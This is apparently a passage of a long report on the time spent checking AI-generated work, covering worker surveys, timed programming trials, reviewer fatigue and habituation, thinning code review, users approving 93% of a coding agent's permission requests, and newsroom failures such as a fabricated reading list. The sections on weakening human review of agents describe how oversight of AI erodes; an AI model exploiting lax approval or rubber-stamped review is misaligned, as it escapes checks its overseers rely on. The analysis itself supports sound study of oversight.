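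Some people's time also costs more than others'. The analyst's 40 minutes are worth $53 at $80 an hour. If the recipient is a partner who costs $240 an hour, her average of 18 minutes costs $72, so the firm saves time on each report but loses $19.

The formula also assumes that the two versions are equally good. It understates the gain if the chatbot helps the analyst cover competitors he would have had no time for, and overstates it if the chatbot's version contains more errors that nobody finds.

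### What software companies found by asking workers

Several software companies have surveyed workers about the time they spend checking and correcting AI output. Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software, announced that rework takes up nearly 40% of the time AI saves. *The hidden work of making AI usable*, from Glean, which sells a workplace AI assistant, compares 11 hours saved each week with 6.4 hours of "botsitting", the company's word for getting usable results from AI. *Most workers spend 3+ hours per week cleaning up AI workslop* (Boulette, 2026) reports results for the automation company Zapier. *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026) comes from Foxit, which makes PDF software.

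| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Weekly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3,200 full-time employees who actively use AI, at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million | Time saved, and time spent correcting, rewriting and verifying | Nearly 40% of the saving lost |
| Glean | 6,000 full-time workers in the US, UK and Australia who work mostly on computers | Time saved, and time spent supplying context, supervising and debugging | 11 hours saved, 6.4 spent |
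| Boulette, for Zapier | 1,100 US users of AI at companies with 250 or more employees | Time spent revising or redoing AI output | 4.5 hours spent |
| Foxit | 400 executives and 1,000 desk-based staff in the US and UK | Time saved, and time spent validating AI output | Executives: 4.6 hours saved, 4 hours 20 minutes spent. Staff: 3.6 hours saved, 3 hours 50 minutes spent |

Once checking time is subtracted from time saved, the executives Foxit surveyed gain 16 minutes a week and the other staff lose 14. Each figure is a small difference between two large guesses, so if the executives overstated their savings by only 10%, their gain would become a loss. Even so, 89% of the executives and 79% of the staff said they felt more productive.

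The sponsors all have products to sell, but it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the figures. They want customers to believe both that AI saves time and that the customers' current tools waste it. Workday blames "one-size-fits-all" tools for the rework. Glean stresses the hours people spend giving AI the context it lacks, and Boulette recommends Zapier's tools for connecting AI to company information.

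Some of the higher figures probably include work that has little to do with AI. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports a survey by Sage, an accounting software company, in which 48% of finance professionals spent at least 15 hours a week on verification and 19% spent more than 30. Thirty hours is most of a working week, and finance staff were spending much of their time reconciling and checking figures long before chatbots arrived.

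Other figures are people's guesses about how others spend their time. Quinn's *AI Burnout Costing UK Firms £29 Billion A Year* describes a survey of 1,000 UK decision-makers for the company UnlikelyAI. They estimated that their staff spend 2 hours 30 minutes a week checking or redoing AI output, compared with 2 hours 41 minutes using the tools. The £29 billion in the title is based on that estimate.

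### Definitions and selection

Much of the apparent disagreement between Workday and Glean comes from what they count. Glean's 6.4 hours include 2.3 hours of supplying context, which belongs with prompting. Supervising the output takes another 2.2 hours and debugging takes 1.7, for a total of 3.9 hours, or 35% of the 11 hours saved. That is close to the 37% that Accounting Today gives as Workday's exact figure. Including all 6.4 hours raises the share to 58%.

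Surveys that subtract checking time from savings can also count it twice. The analyst might say AI saves him 105 minutes on a report, thinking only of the drafting, or 40 minutes, thinking of the whole job. If he also reports spending 65 minutes on checking and correcting, subtracting that from 105 gives the correct saving of 40 minutes, but subtracting it from 40 gives a false loss of 25 minutes. The loss Foxit reports for ordinary staff would disappear if even a modest share of them had answered in the second way.

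"Time saved" can also include work that nobody would have done by hand. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. In its example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. If the dashboard would have taken two days by hand, she could claim to have saved two days, but without AI she might have made do with a simple chart. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, respondents estimated that they created 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, though this figure is also self-reported.

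The results also depend on who was surveyed. Workday and Zapier surveyed people who use AI, so they missed anyone who had tried it and given up because checking took too long. Half of Workday's respondents were in leadership roles, according to FM magazine's *AI speeds up work but fails to deliver real business value*. Leaders may be more optimistic about AI, since 60% of executives in Foxit's survey were highly confident in its output, compared with a third of other staff.

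An average time saving can also describe very few of the workers it covers. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), an academic survey, found that time savings were highly concentrated in some occupations. Workers also took part of the saved time as leisure during working hours, which benefits them but doesn't add to the firm's output.

### Workslop and the time it costs recipients

BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab tried to measure how much of other people's time AI users take up. In August and September 2025, they asked 1,150 full-time US desk workers about workslop. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received some in the previous month, and respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received. Dealing with each case took an average of 1 hour 56 minutes. Of the respondents,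 53% admitted that at least some of the work they sent was workslop.

The Decoder reports that the largest share of workslop, 40%, came from coworkers at the same level, while 18% went from staff to their managers and 16% from managers to their staff. The remaining 26% may have come from clients, suppliers or others. Workslop was more common in professional services and technology. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* reports that 54% of managers received it, compared with 38.5% of people who managed nobody, perhaps because managers receive work from more people.

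BetterUp put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year in a company of 10,000 where 40% are affected. The estimate is probably too high. BetterUp's article gives a sample of 1,004 and an average of 1 hour 51 minutes per case, about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work. On that comparison, someone would have spent most of that time anyway, so the loss per case is much nearer 20 minutes than two hours.

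Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as workslop. Some of it may have been poor work that a colleague wrote without AI. The survey also has no figure for how much time people spent on bad reports before chatbots.

Workslop can take up time even after the recipient has fixed it, because it changes how people treat the sender. In BetterUp's survey, 42% of recipients thought the sender less trustworthy and 32% were less willing to work with that person again. One participant in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) described being "on guard for any future work from that person". In that study, 187 respondents (18.9%) said AI had moved work to the recipient instead of removing it. Fourteen objected to colleagues who attached a warning that the content was AI-generated and needed checking, since this left them to do the check the sender had skipped.

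A survey at JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, is unusual in covering both the time AI saves its users and the time their colleagues lose to it. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed answers from 412 employees. Technical staff evaluated coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks in several steps. In 91% of these evaluations, they said the agent had saved them time that week, with a median of 10 hours. Asked separately, 55% of employees said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week.

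The 10 hours don't account for this time, because employees reported only the time their own tool had saved or lost them. Even if 1.6 hours came off every user's saving, most of the saving would remain. But team leads handled such material more often than others (73% against 50%) and reported no greater benefit from AI, which fits the shift of effort to senior reviewers. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint, argues that employers should measure the time a whole workflow takes, since the user's own savings leave out the time judges, clients or colleagues spend on repairs.

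### What happened when researchers timed the work

To say how much time AI saves, people have to know how long the work would have taken without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they know this. The METR researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers completed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

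Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But they took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had recorded how long each task took, so their mistake was in how they compared that time with working without AI. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

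An error of this size would be much larger than the 16 minutes that Foxit's executives seem to gain. Some reported savings may still be real, since office workers may judge the time they spend on routine letters better than these programmers judged their time with unfamiliar tools. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before.

Checking explains part of the slowdown but probably not most of it. Screen recordings showed that programmers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it, or about 11 and 5 minutes of a 119-minute task. They also spent time prompting, and sat idle somewhat more. Becker and colleagues thought the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects and the size of the code had contributed to the slowdown, and warned against applying the result to other settings.

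Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had taken part before were now 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new recruits were 4% faster. The confidence intervals run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the first group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the second, so both include no effect.

METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the trial lacked the people and tasks that would have shown it. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made their hours hard to count. METR calls its own data "only very weak evidence"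 of how much the speedup has increased. The trial therefore no longer supports the claim that AI slows experienced programmers down, but it doesn't establish a net gain either.

Clearer gains come from tasks that people can check quickly. Becker and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues that found a 56% speedup, and a 2024 trial by Paradis and colleagues that found 21%. Programmers in the 2023 experiment had to build a simple web server that passed automatic tests, so their times include getting the code to work, but the tests did much of the checking. Translators in the English–Hindi study also saved time, and they too could check their work quickly.

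Some of the benefit may appear as better work in the same time. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a controlled study of professional preparation, participants had 15 minutes to prepare from a case file. AI improved the quality of their preparation, but measuring only the time spent would have missed this. None of the AI versions made the work feel like less effort than reading the file without AI. People who received a full AI analysis at the start had to read that as well as the file.

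### Whether certifying the work is the new bottleneck

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, argues in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that checking will limit what AI adds to productivity. Earlier computers sped up calculation and the search for information. A spreadsheet could spread a wrong input through a budget, but its arithmetic was reliable, so people didn't have to redo the sums. AI produces the analysis or the text itself and can be wrong in ways that look plausible. Someone accountable for the result must check it, which takes the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey also expects errors to do more damage as AI systems move money or change code on their own.

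The market report is an example of such a bottleneck. Even if prompting the chatbot took no time, the analyst would still spend 65 minutes checking and correcting, so he could never produce reports twice as fast as he does by hand. Frey cites the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu, who argue that as the cost of producing work approaches zero, people's limited capacity to verify it becomes the constraint.

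Data from software teams partly support this view. O'Reilly reports that CircleCI, a company that runs automatic tests on new code, saw activity rise by 59% while the amount reaching the main version of the software fell by 7% for the median team. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which individual gains persisted but review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster. But if review time starts low, even a rapid increase can be smaller than the time saved on writing. A team that doubles its reviewing from two hours to four while cutting ten hours of writing saves eight hours overall.

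Frey's own examples show that the bottleneck depends on the task. He contrasts METR's 2025 trial with a large field study of customer support, in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average. Novices gained much more, and the most experienced staff gained little. He attributes the gain partly to standardised tasks, whose outputs are easier to evaluate.

Most users still report a net benefit from AI. About 60% of the time saved remains after rework in Workday's figures, and 4.6 hours a week remain in Glean's. In Boulette's survey, 92% said AI made them more productive, even though they spent an average of 4.5 hours a week repairing its output. METR's trial makes such answers weak evidence of how much time people save, but it would be surprising if nearly all these users were wrong about work they do every day.

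Boulette's results don't directly show that checking takes less time as people gain skill, which is also part of the hopeful view. Employees trained by their employer spent five hours a week on repairs, compared with two for those without training, yet 94% of the trained group said AI made them more productive, compared with 69% of the untrained. Boulette attributes this to trained people using AI more and for harder tasks. That is plausible, but employers may also choose to train the people who already benefit most. A survey would have to measure checking time per document to show that training makes checking faster.

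Better tools could save more time, depending on which part of the work they shorten. A more accurate chatbot mainly reduces the time spent on corrections. If the analyst's corrections fell from 20 minutes to 5, he would save 55 minutes per report instead of 40, but he would still need 45 minutes to check the report. If the tool also linked each figure to the passage it came from and cut the check to 20 minutes, he would save 80. Firms can already get some of this benefit by using AI for tasks whose output is quick to review, and Accounting Today reports that finance departments tend to introduce it there first.

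## How checking decays under volume and deadline pressure

The analyst's market report took 45 minutes to check, and AI will keep saving his firm time only if he checks later reports just as well. Reviewers often check less carefully over weeks and months. The cause may be volume (too many documents for the time available), habit (paying less attention because the output has usually been right), rarity (seeing so few errors that they stop expecting any) or fatigue. These causes often occur together but call for different responses. A second reviewer, for example, reduces the amount each person has to check but does little about habit.

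### More documents than hours

Suppose a senior reviewer at the consultancy has six hours a day for reviewing, and a proper check takes 40 minutes. She can check nine documents a day. If twenty arrive every day, she has 18 minutes for each. If she still takes 40 minutes, she leaves eleven unchecked a day. By Friday evening she has 55 waiting, which is more than six days' work.

Checking each document less thoroughly can be a sensible response. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day to check twenty documents, and 5% of documents contain a consequential error. Suppose also that a 40-minute check catches 70% of these errors and an 18-minute check catches 45%. She would catch an average of 0.32 errors a day by spending 40 minutes on each of nine documents and ignoring the rest, but 0.45 by spending 18 minutes on all twenty. If the shorter check leaves no time to open the sources, however, it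 may catch less than 32% of the errors. She would then do better to check nine documents thoroughly and send out the others marked as unchecked.

In practice she may choose neither plan, because at 9 a.m. she doesn't know that twenty documents will arrive. If she spends 40 minutes on each of the first six, she has two hours left for the other fourteen, or less than nine minutes each. She then checks the early documents more thoroughly than the late ones, even if an error in a late one could do more harm.

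The volume of work can grow without anyone setting a quota. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, describes how employees at a US technology company worked faster, took on more kinds of task and worked during more hours of the day. The company, which had about 200 employees, offered AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Ranganathan and Ye studied it from April to December 2025, observing work in person two days a week, following internal communication channels and holding more than 40 in-depth interviews.

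Product managers and designers began writing code, and engineers spent more time reviewing and correcting it. Requests for help often came through chat messages or quick conversations at an engineer's desk, outside formal code review. Employees also sent prompts during lunch and ran several AI agents at once, so they had more outputs to check and fewer breaks. Many felt more pressure than before they used AI, because faster work had become normal.

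In an interview with Laura Counts for Berkeley's business school, Ye said that constant switching and reduced recovery can impair judgement and increase errors. That is plausible, but the published findings only describe how people worked and felt and don't include how many errors they missed.

### Habit and rarity

Habit can weaken checking even when a reviewer has plenty of time. *Cognitive Offloading in Human-GenAI Collaboration* (Xu, Xue and Tarafdar, 2026), which draws on interviews with 45 professionals at a US public university, concludes that as people hand more of their thinking to AI, they accept its output less critically and do less to compensate for its faults. Some respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey had also stopped checking as they came to trust the results.

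In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with help from an AI whose quality he varied. Recruiters with the better AI put in less time and effort, were more likely to accept its recommendation, and made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker AI. The AI recommended candidates rather than writing text, so the size of the effect may differ for chatbots.

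People can miss more errors when errors are rare, even if they have no opinion of the system they are checking. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. They also gave up each search sooner when tools were rare.

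Later work by Wolfe's group suggested that people mostly became more willing to answer that nothing was there, rather than worse at seeing targets. In Woods's terms, they wanted more evidence before raising an alarm. Searching an image takes seconds and needs no source document, so these percentages don't apply directly to office work. But an office reviewer who rarely finds errors also has a reason to stop looking sooner.

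Reviewers can end up finding errors very rarely. If 20% of documents contain an error and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, she finds an error in about one of every six documents. If only 2% contain an error and she catches 40%, she finds an error in one of every 125. At nine documents a day, that is one error in nearly three working weeks.

### Fatigue

The evidence on fatigue comes mainly from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey that Hallsworth cited. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), which reports the survey, defines brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. The survey covered 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies in January 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, 58% were individual contributors and 41% were leaders.

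Axios's *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users said they had experienced this kind of fatigue. People who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but reported productivity fell sharply among those who used four or more (Fortune, 2026). The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry*, a newsletter article based partly on an interview with one of the researchers, links brain fry to 39% more major errors, meaning mistakes that affect safety or change an outcome.

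A single survey can't show that fatigue caused those errors. An overloaded job may itself lead people to use more tools, feel more tired and make more mistakes. The survey's word "ever" also covers anything from one bad afternoon to months of exhaustion. The survey is fairly good evidence that overseeing AI tires some people, but it didn't measure how many errors they catch when tired.

The newsletter's author, who is also an adviser to BCG, described what such a test might find. Around two o'clock one Friday, after a day of AI-assisted research, the author noticed they had started skimming and were missing mistakes that would have been obvious an hour earlier. They recovered after a run and a quiet Saturday morning. Rest is much less likely to help a reviewer whose attention has slipped because the output is usually right.

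### From full reading to approval

Workers' accounts suggest that checking shrinks in stages. Some of the social workers who used transcription tools checked every line, while others skimmed for two minutes. Some people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues checked what looked suspicious, and some of the overloaded experts described by Tate and Yang "let it go". This order is pieced together from different people in different jobs, and researchers have not watched one reviewer go through it.

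The bus briefing had an invented audit, a wrong subsidy, a missing vote, a faulty inference and an unsuitable tone. The assistant can find fewer of these problems at each stage.

| Stage | What the assistant does | What she could still find |
|---|---|---|
| Full reading | Reads the committee report and traces every claim | All five errors |
| Skimming | Reads the briefing quickly and looks up a few figures | The tone, perhaps the faulty inference, and the subsidy if she looks it up |
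| Checking what looks odd | Glances at the briefing and looks up only what surprises her | The tone, and the subsidy if £4.2 million surprises her |
| Approving | Opens the file and sends it on | None |

She starts missing the most errors when she moves from full reading to skimming. Once she stops reading the committee report, she has almost no chance of noticing the missing vote. She may not feel that her checking has become much worse, because she still reads the briefing and corrects things in it. Moving from skimming to just approving the briefing saves less time and adds fewer missed errors, though a manager would be more likely to object to it.

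The last stage is rubber-stamping, which means approving output without any check that could have led the reviewer to reject it. A reviewer can also return to an earlier stage. If she lets through an error that embarrasses her, she will probably read the next few documents in full.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies keep records that show how review changes as volume grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the software) per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from a panel of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

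By April 2026, the average active developer at the company was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their earlier level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
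|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with reviewers having a fixed amount of time for careful review and approving the extra pull requests without it. But a reviewer may also approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong.

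Some of the change was company policy: late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. It kept up with the higher volume by putting a smaller share of its code through careful review, which did not get faster. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise in volume.

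Reviewers don't seem to have treated AI-written code more leniently than other code. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-authored received 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. This suggests that the decline in reviewing was due more to volume than to trust in AI.

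Although pull requests got less review, the usual signs of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly. A manager might conclude that the lost review had been unnecessary.

But flat merge and revert rates are as consistent with thin review as with careful review. The merge rate depends on what reviewers accept, and reviewers who look less closely tend to accept more. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pull requests contain a serious fault, and careful review lets 20 of them through while thin review lets 40 through. If developers revert one in ten of the faulty changes that get through, reverts rise from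 two per thousand pull requests to four. Ordinary variation or a growing number of harmless changes could easily hide that increase.

It is also possible that the human comments had never caught many serious faults, or that the automated reviewers now catch them. He and colleagues found that authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. They see their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say the measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. This conclusion seems fair for one company that was unusually keen on AI.

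Evidence from other software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and this share held steady. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few people who submit a lot may account for it.

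Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% when counting only projects that were active throughout. The group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so agents can't fully explain the low rate.

In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, although pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than people's did. Reviewers may approve a change quickly because they are careless or because the change is small and simple, and the second paper suggests that agents' changes may be narrower in scope.

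### Experiments with a countdown

Experiments can separate time pressure from the other causes. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone the first time and saw an AI's estimate when they repeated the task at least two weeks later. For half the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown.

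The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test, as the true figure. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right without AI switched to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without. But these mistaken estimates missed the true figure by more under time pressure, an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. That difference is tentative because there were so few cases.

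The AI also led experts to correct 29 wrong judgements and made their estimates more accurate on average. They were off by 12.2 points with the AI and a countdown, compared with 13.6 when they worked alone without a countdown. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the experiment, found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first figure did. Its influence grew under time pressure, while more experienced experts relied on it less.

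In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

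In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Participants who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the time limit and 74.6% of the time without the limit, not a reliable difference. Among participants with access to the chatbot, however, time pressure reduced the share of puzzles solved from 51.9% to 38.9%.

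In the third experiment, with 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, still less than half, while the others rejected 20.0%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of everything. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

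Neither countdown made people accept wrong advice more often. For the puzzles, one reason may be that people rejected only about a quarter of the wrong answers even with unlimited time, so there was little checking for a deadline to remove. A deadline could remove far more checking from a reviewer who normally spends 40 minutes with the sources. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that real deadline pressure comes from the volume of specimens to assess, not from a countdown on each one.

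*Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) describes a planned experiment that is closer to office work. Participants will receive a literature review with fabricated citations, and system logs will record whether they check it under different levels of time pressure.

### Approving an agent's requests

Some people now have to approve an AI's actions as well as its documents. A coding agent may ask permission before changing a file or running a command, and can do so dozens of times in an afternoon. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these permission requests.

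Like a merge rate, the 93% approval rate doesn't show how carefully people looked. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A user who approves 93% refuses 70, and those 70 could include all ten harmful requests or none. The approval rate should be high if most requests are harmless, but giving the same answer nearly every time can make approving a habit.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some were apparently still checking, by watching the work and intervening when something seemed wrong instead of approving each step. This saves attention for the steps that matter, but it works only if they notice a harmful action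 in time.

Fatigue can build up quickly when a person has to approve everything important. A reader of The Work Forward's article described approving the work of an autonomous agent that had carried out 3,000 tasks in a few months. By the fourteenth product at eleven at night, the reader wrote, "I wasn't making good decisions anymore".

### Whether better models make the problem worse

Better models make errors less often, so reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of them. Whether more errors get through depends on how much the model improves and how far that share falls.

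| Situation | Documents with an error | Catch rate | Documents with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, careful reviewer | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| Slightly better model, less careful reviewer | 15% | 60% | 6% |
| Much better model, much less careful reviewer | 2% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Much better model, careful reviewer | 2% | 80% | 0.4% |

When the model improves a lot, fewer errors get through even though the reviewer has become much worse at finding them. Even if she stopped checking, only 2% of documents would go out with an error, half as many as when she checked the older model's work carefully. Better models can therefore make checking worse while the documents improve. When the model improves only a little, the documents can get worse too. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, for example, did worse when they had the better AI.

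The firm can also lose more overall if the remaining errors are more expensive. The share of uncaught errors falls from 4% to 1.2%, so total losses rise if each one costs more than 3.3 times as much as before. That could happen if the firm trusts the better model with larger contracts, or if the model has stopped making the cheap, obvious mistakes but still makes the expensive ones.

More output has the same effect on the total. If the firm produces 3.3 times as many documents, about as many uncaught errors reach clients as before, even though each document is less likely to contain one. Total output at the company that He and colleagues studied grew almost that much. If the firm produces only twice as many documents but each uncaught error also costs twice as much, it loses 20% more than it did with the older model.

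The reviewer may also carry her habits over to work the model does badly. Suppose the firm starts using the better model for a new kind of analysis, and 20% of the documents it produces contain an error. If she still catches only 40% of the errors, 12% of the documents go out with one, three times the rate when she checked the older model's work carefully.

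## Editing AI-generated articles in news and online publishing

News publishers can't hide missed errors as easily as consultancies can, because readers, rivals and the people quoted all see the finished article. Publishers' corrections and apologies since 2023 are an unusually full public record of how people check AI text. The record overrepresents failures, because hardly anyone writes about AI-drafted articles that were accurate.

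### What the editor has to check

When a reporter submits an article, the editor can ask who said something and where a figure came from. There are no interviews or notes behind a chatbot's draft, so if a news website uses a chatbot to write a 600-word article about a council's plan to close a swimming pool, the editor has to trace everything in it herself.

| What she checks | How | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
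| Sources | Opens the five documents and web pages the article relies on, and confirms that they support it | 15 |
| Quotations | Compares each one, word for word, with a recording or the original text | 10 |
| Figures | Finds each one in a source and recalculates any percentages | 10 |
| Names | Looks up people, job titles and organisations | 8 |
| Originality | Searches for sentences that match other publications | 5 |

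These checks take 48 minutes, so she can edit ten such articles in an eight-hour day. At $30 an hour, editing each one costs the site $24. If an article earns only $15 in advertising, half an hour of her time uses up all the revenue. In that time she could check the sources, quotations and originality, but not the figures and names. She might also miss that the article leaves out the council's offer to open another pool, because she opens the documents only to confirm what the article contains.

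Those numbers are invented, but some sites publish too fast for checks like these. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) described a reporter who appeared to be using AI heavily and was writing more than 50 stories a day for Quartz, a business news site. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes to produce and check each story. Ten minutes might be enough to rewrite a short press release and compare the two versions, but not to open five sources.

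### AI text with nominal editing

Nominal editing means publishing AI-generated text as human-edited when no one edited it, or when the editing was too slight to catch plain errors. The best-known example is the technology site CNET, which began publishing short personal finance explainers drafted by its own AI system in November 2022. After criticism, its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that an editor with expertise in the topic had reviewed, fact-checked and edited every story, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures.

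One of CNET's AI-written explainers stated that a $10,000 deposit at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year, instead of $300. An editor could have noticed this without opening a source. After someone outside CNET pointed out an error, the site audited all 77 articles. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that CNET corrected 41 of them, or 53%. Guglielmo said a small number needed substantial correction, while others had minor faults such as incomplete company names or vague language. CNET also edited some articles because of plagiarism.

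The 53% is therefore not the share of articles with serious errors. It can't show what share of errors the editors caught either, because nobody outside CNET knows how many they had already removed. A similar audit of human-written articles would also have found some faults.

CNET Money published 77 AI-generated articles in under three months, or only one or two each working day, and they made up 1% of its content, according to MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected*. Gizmodo thought the editors' failure seemed inevitable, since it is easy to miss an error while sifting through piles of AI posts, but volume is a weak explanation unless the same few editors had a great deal of other work. The editors may have expected explainers on simple subjects to be right.

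In August 2023, the newspaper company Gannett paused its automated reports on high-school sport after one of them included the name of a blank template field where the winning team's mascot should have been. The mistake was in the opening sentence, so anyone who started reading would have seen it. In November, Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews under the names of nonexistent authors, with AI-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher replied that a supplier had provided the reviews and assured it that people wrote and edited them.

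Relying on a supplier also led to a widely mocked failure in 2025. On Sunday, May 18, the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement with a reading list that included *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende. Allende is a real novelist, but 404 Media reported that she never wrote this book, in *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (2025). More than half of the books on the list were fake, according to Fortune (2025).

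Several people and companies could have caught this before publication:

- **The writer.** Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, used AI to make the list and republished what it gave him. He said he would normally have checked that everything was legitimate, Latin Times (2025) reported.
- **The distributor.** King Features, part of the publisher Hearst, had hired Buscaglia to create the 64-page supplement. It had a "strict policy" against using AI, and ended its relationship with him.
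- **The Sun-Times.** Its circulation department licensed the supplement, and nobody in the editorial team reviewed it, according to the newspaper's statement in Popverse. A spokesman for its owner explained that it had historically not reviewed such inserts because they came from a newspaper publisher, as Willison (2025) records.
- **The Philadelphia Inquirer.** It distributed the same supplement.

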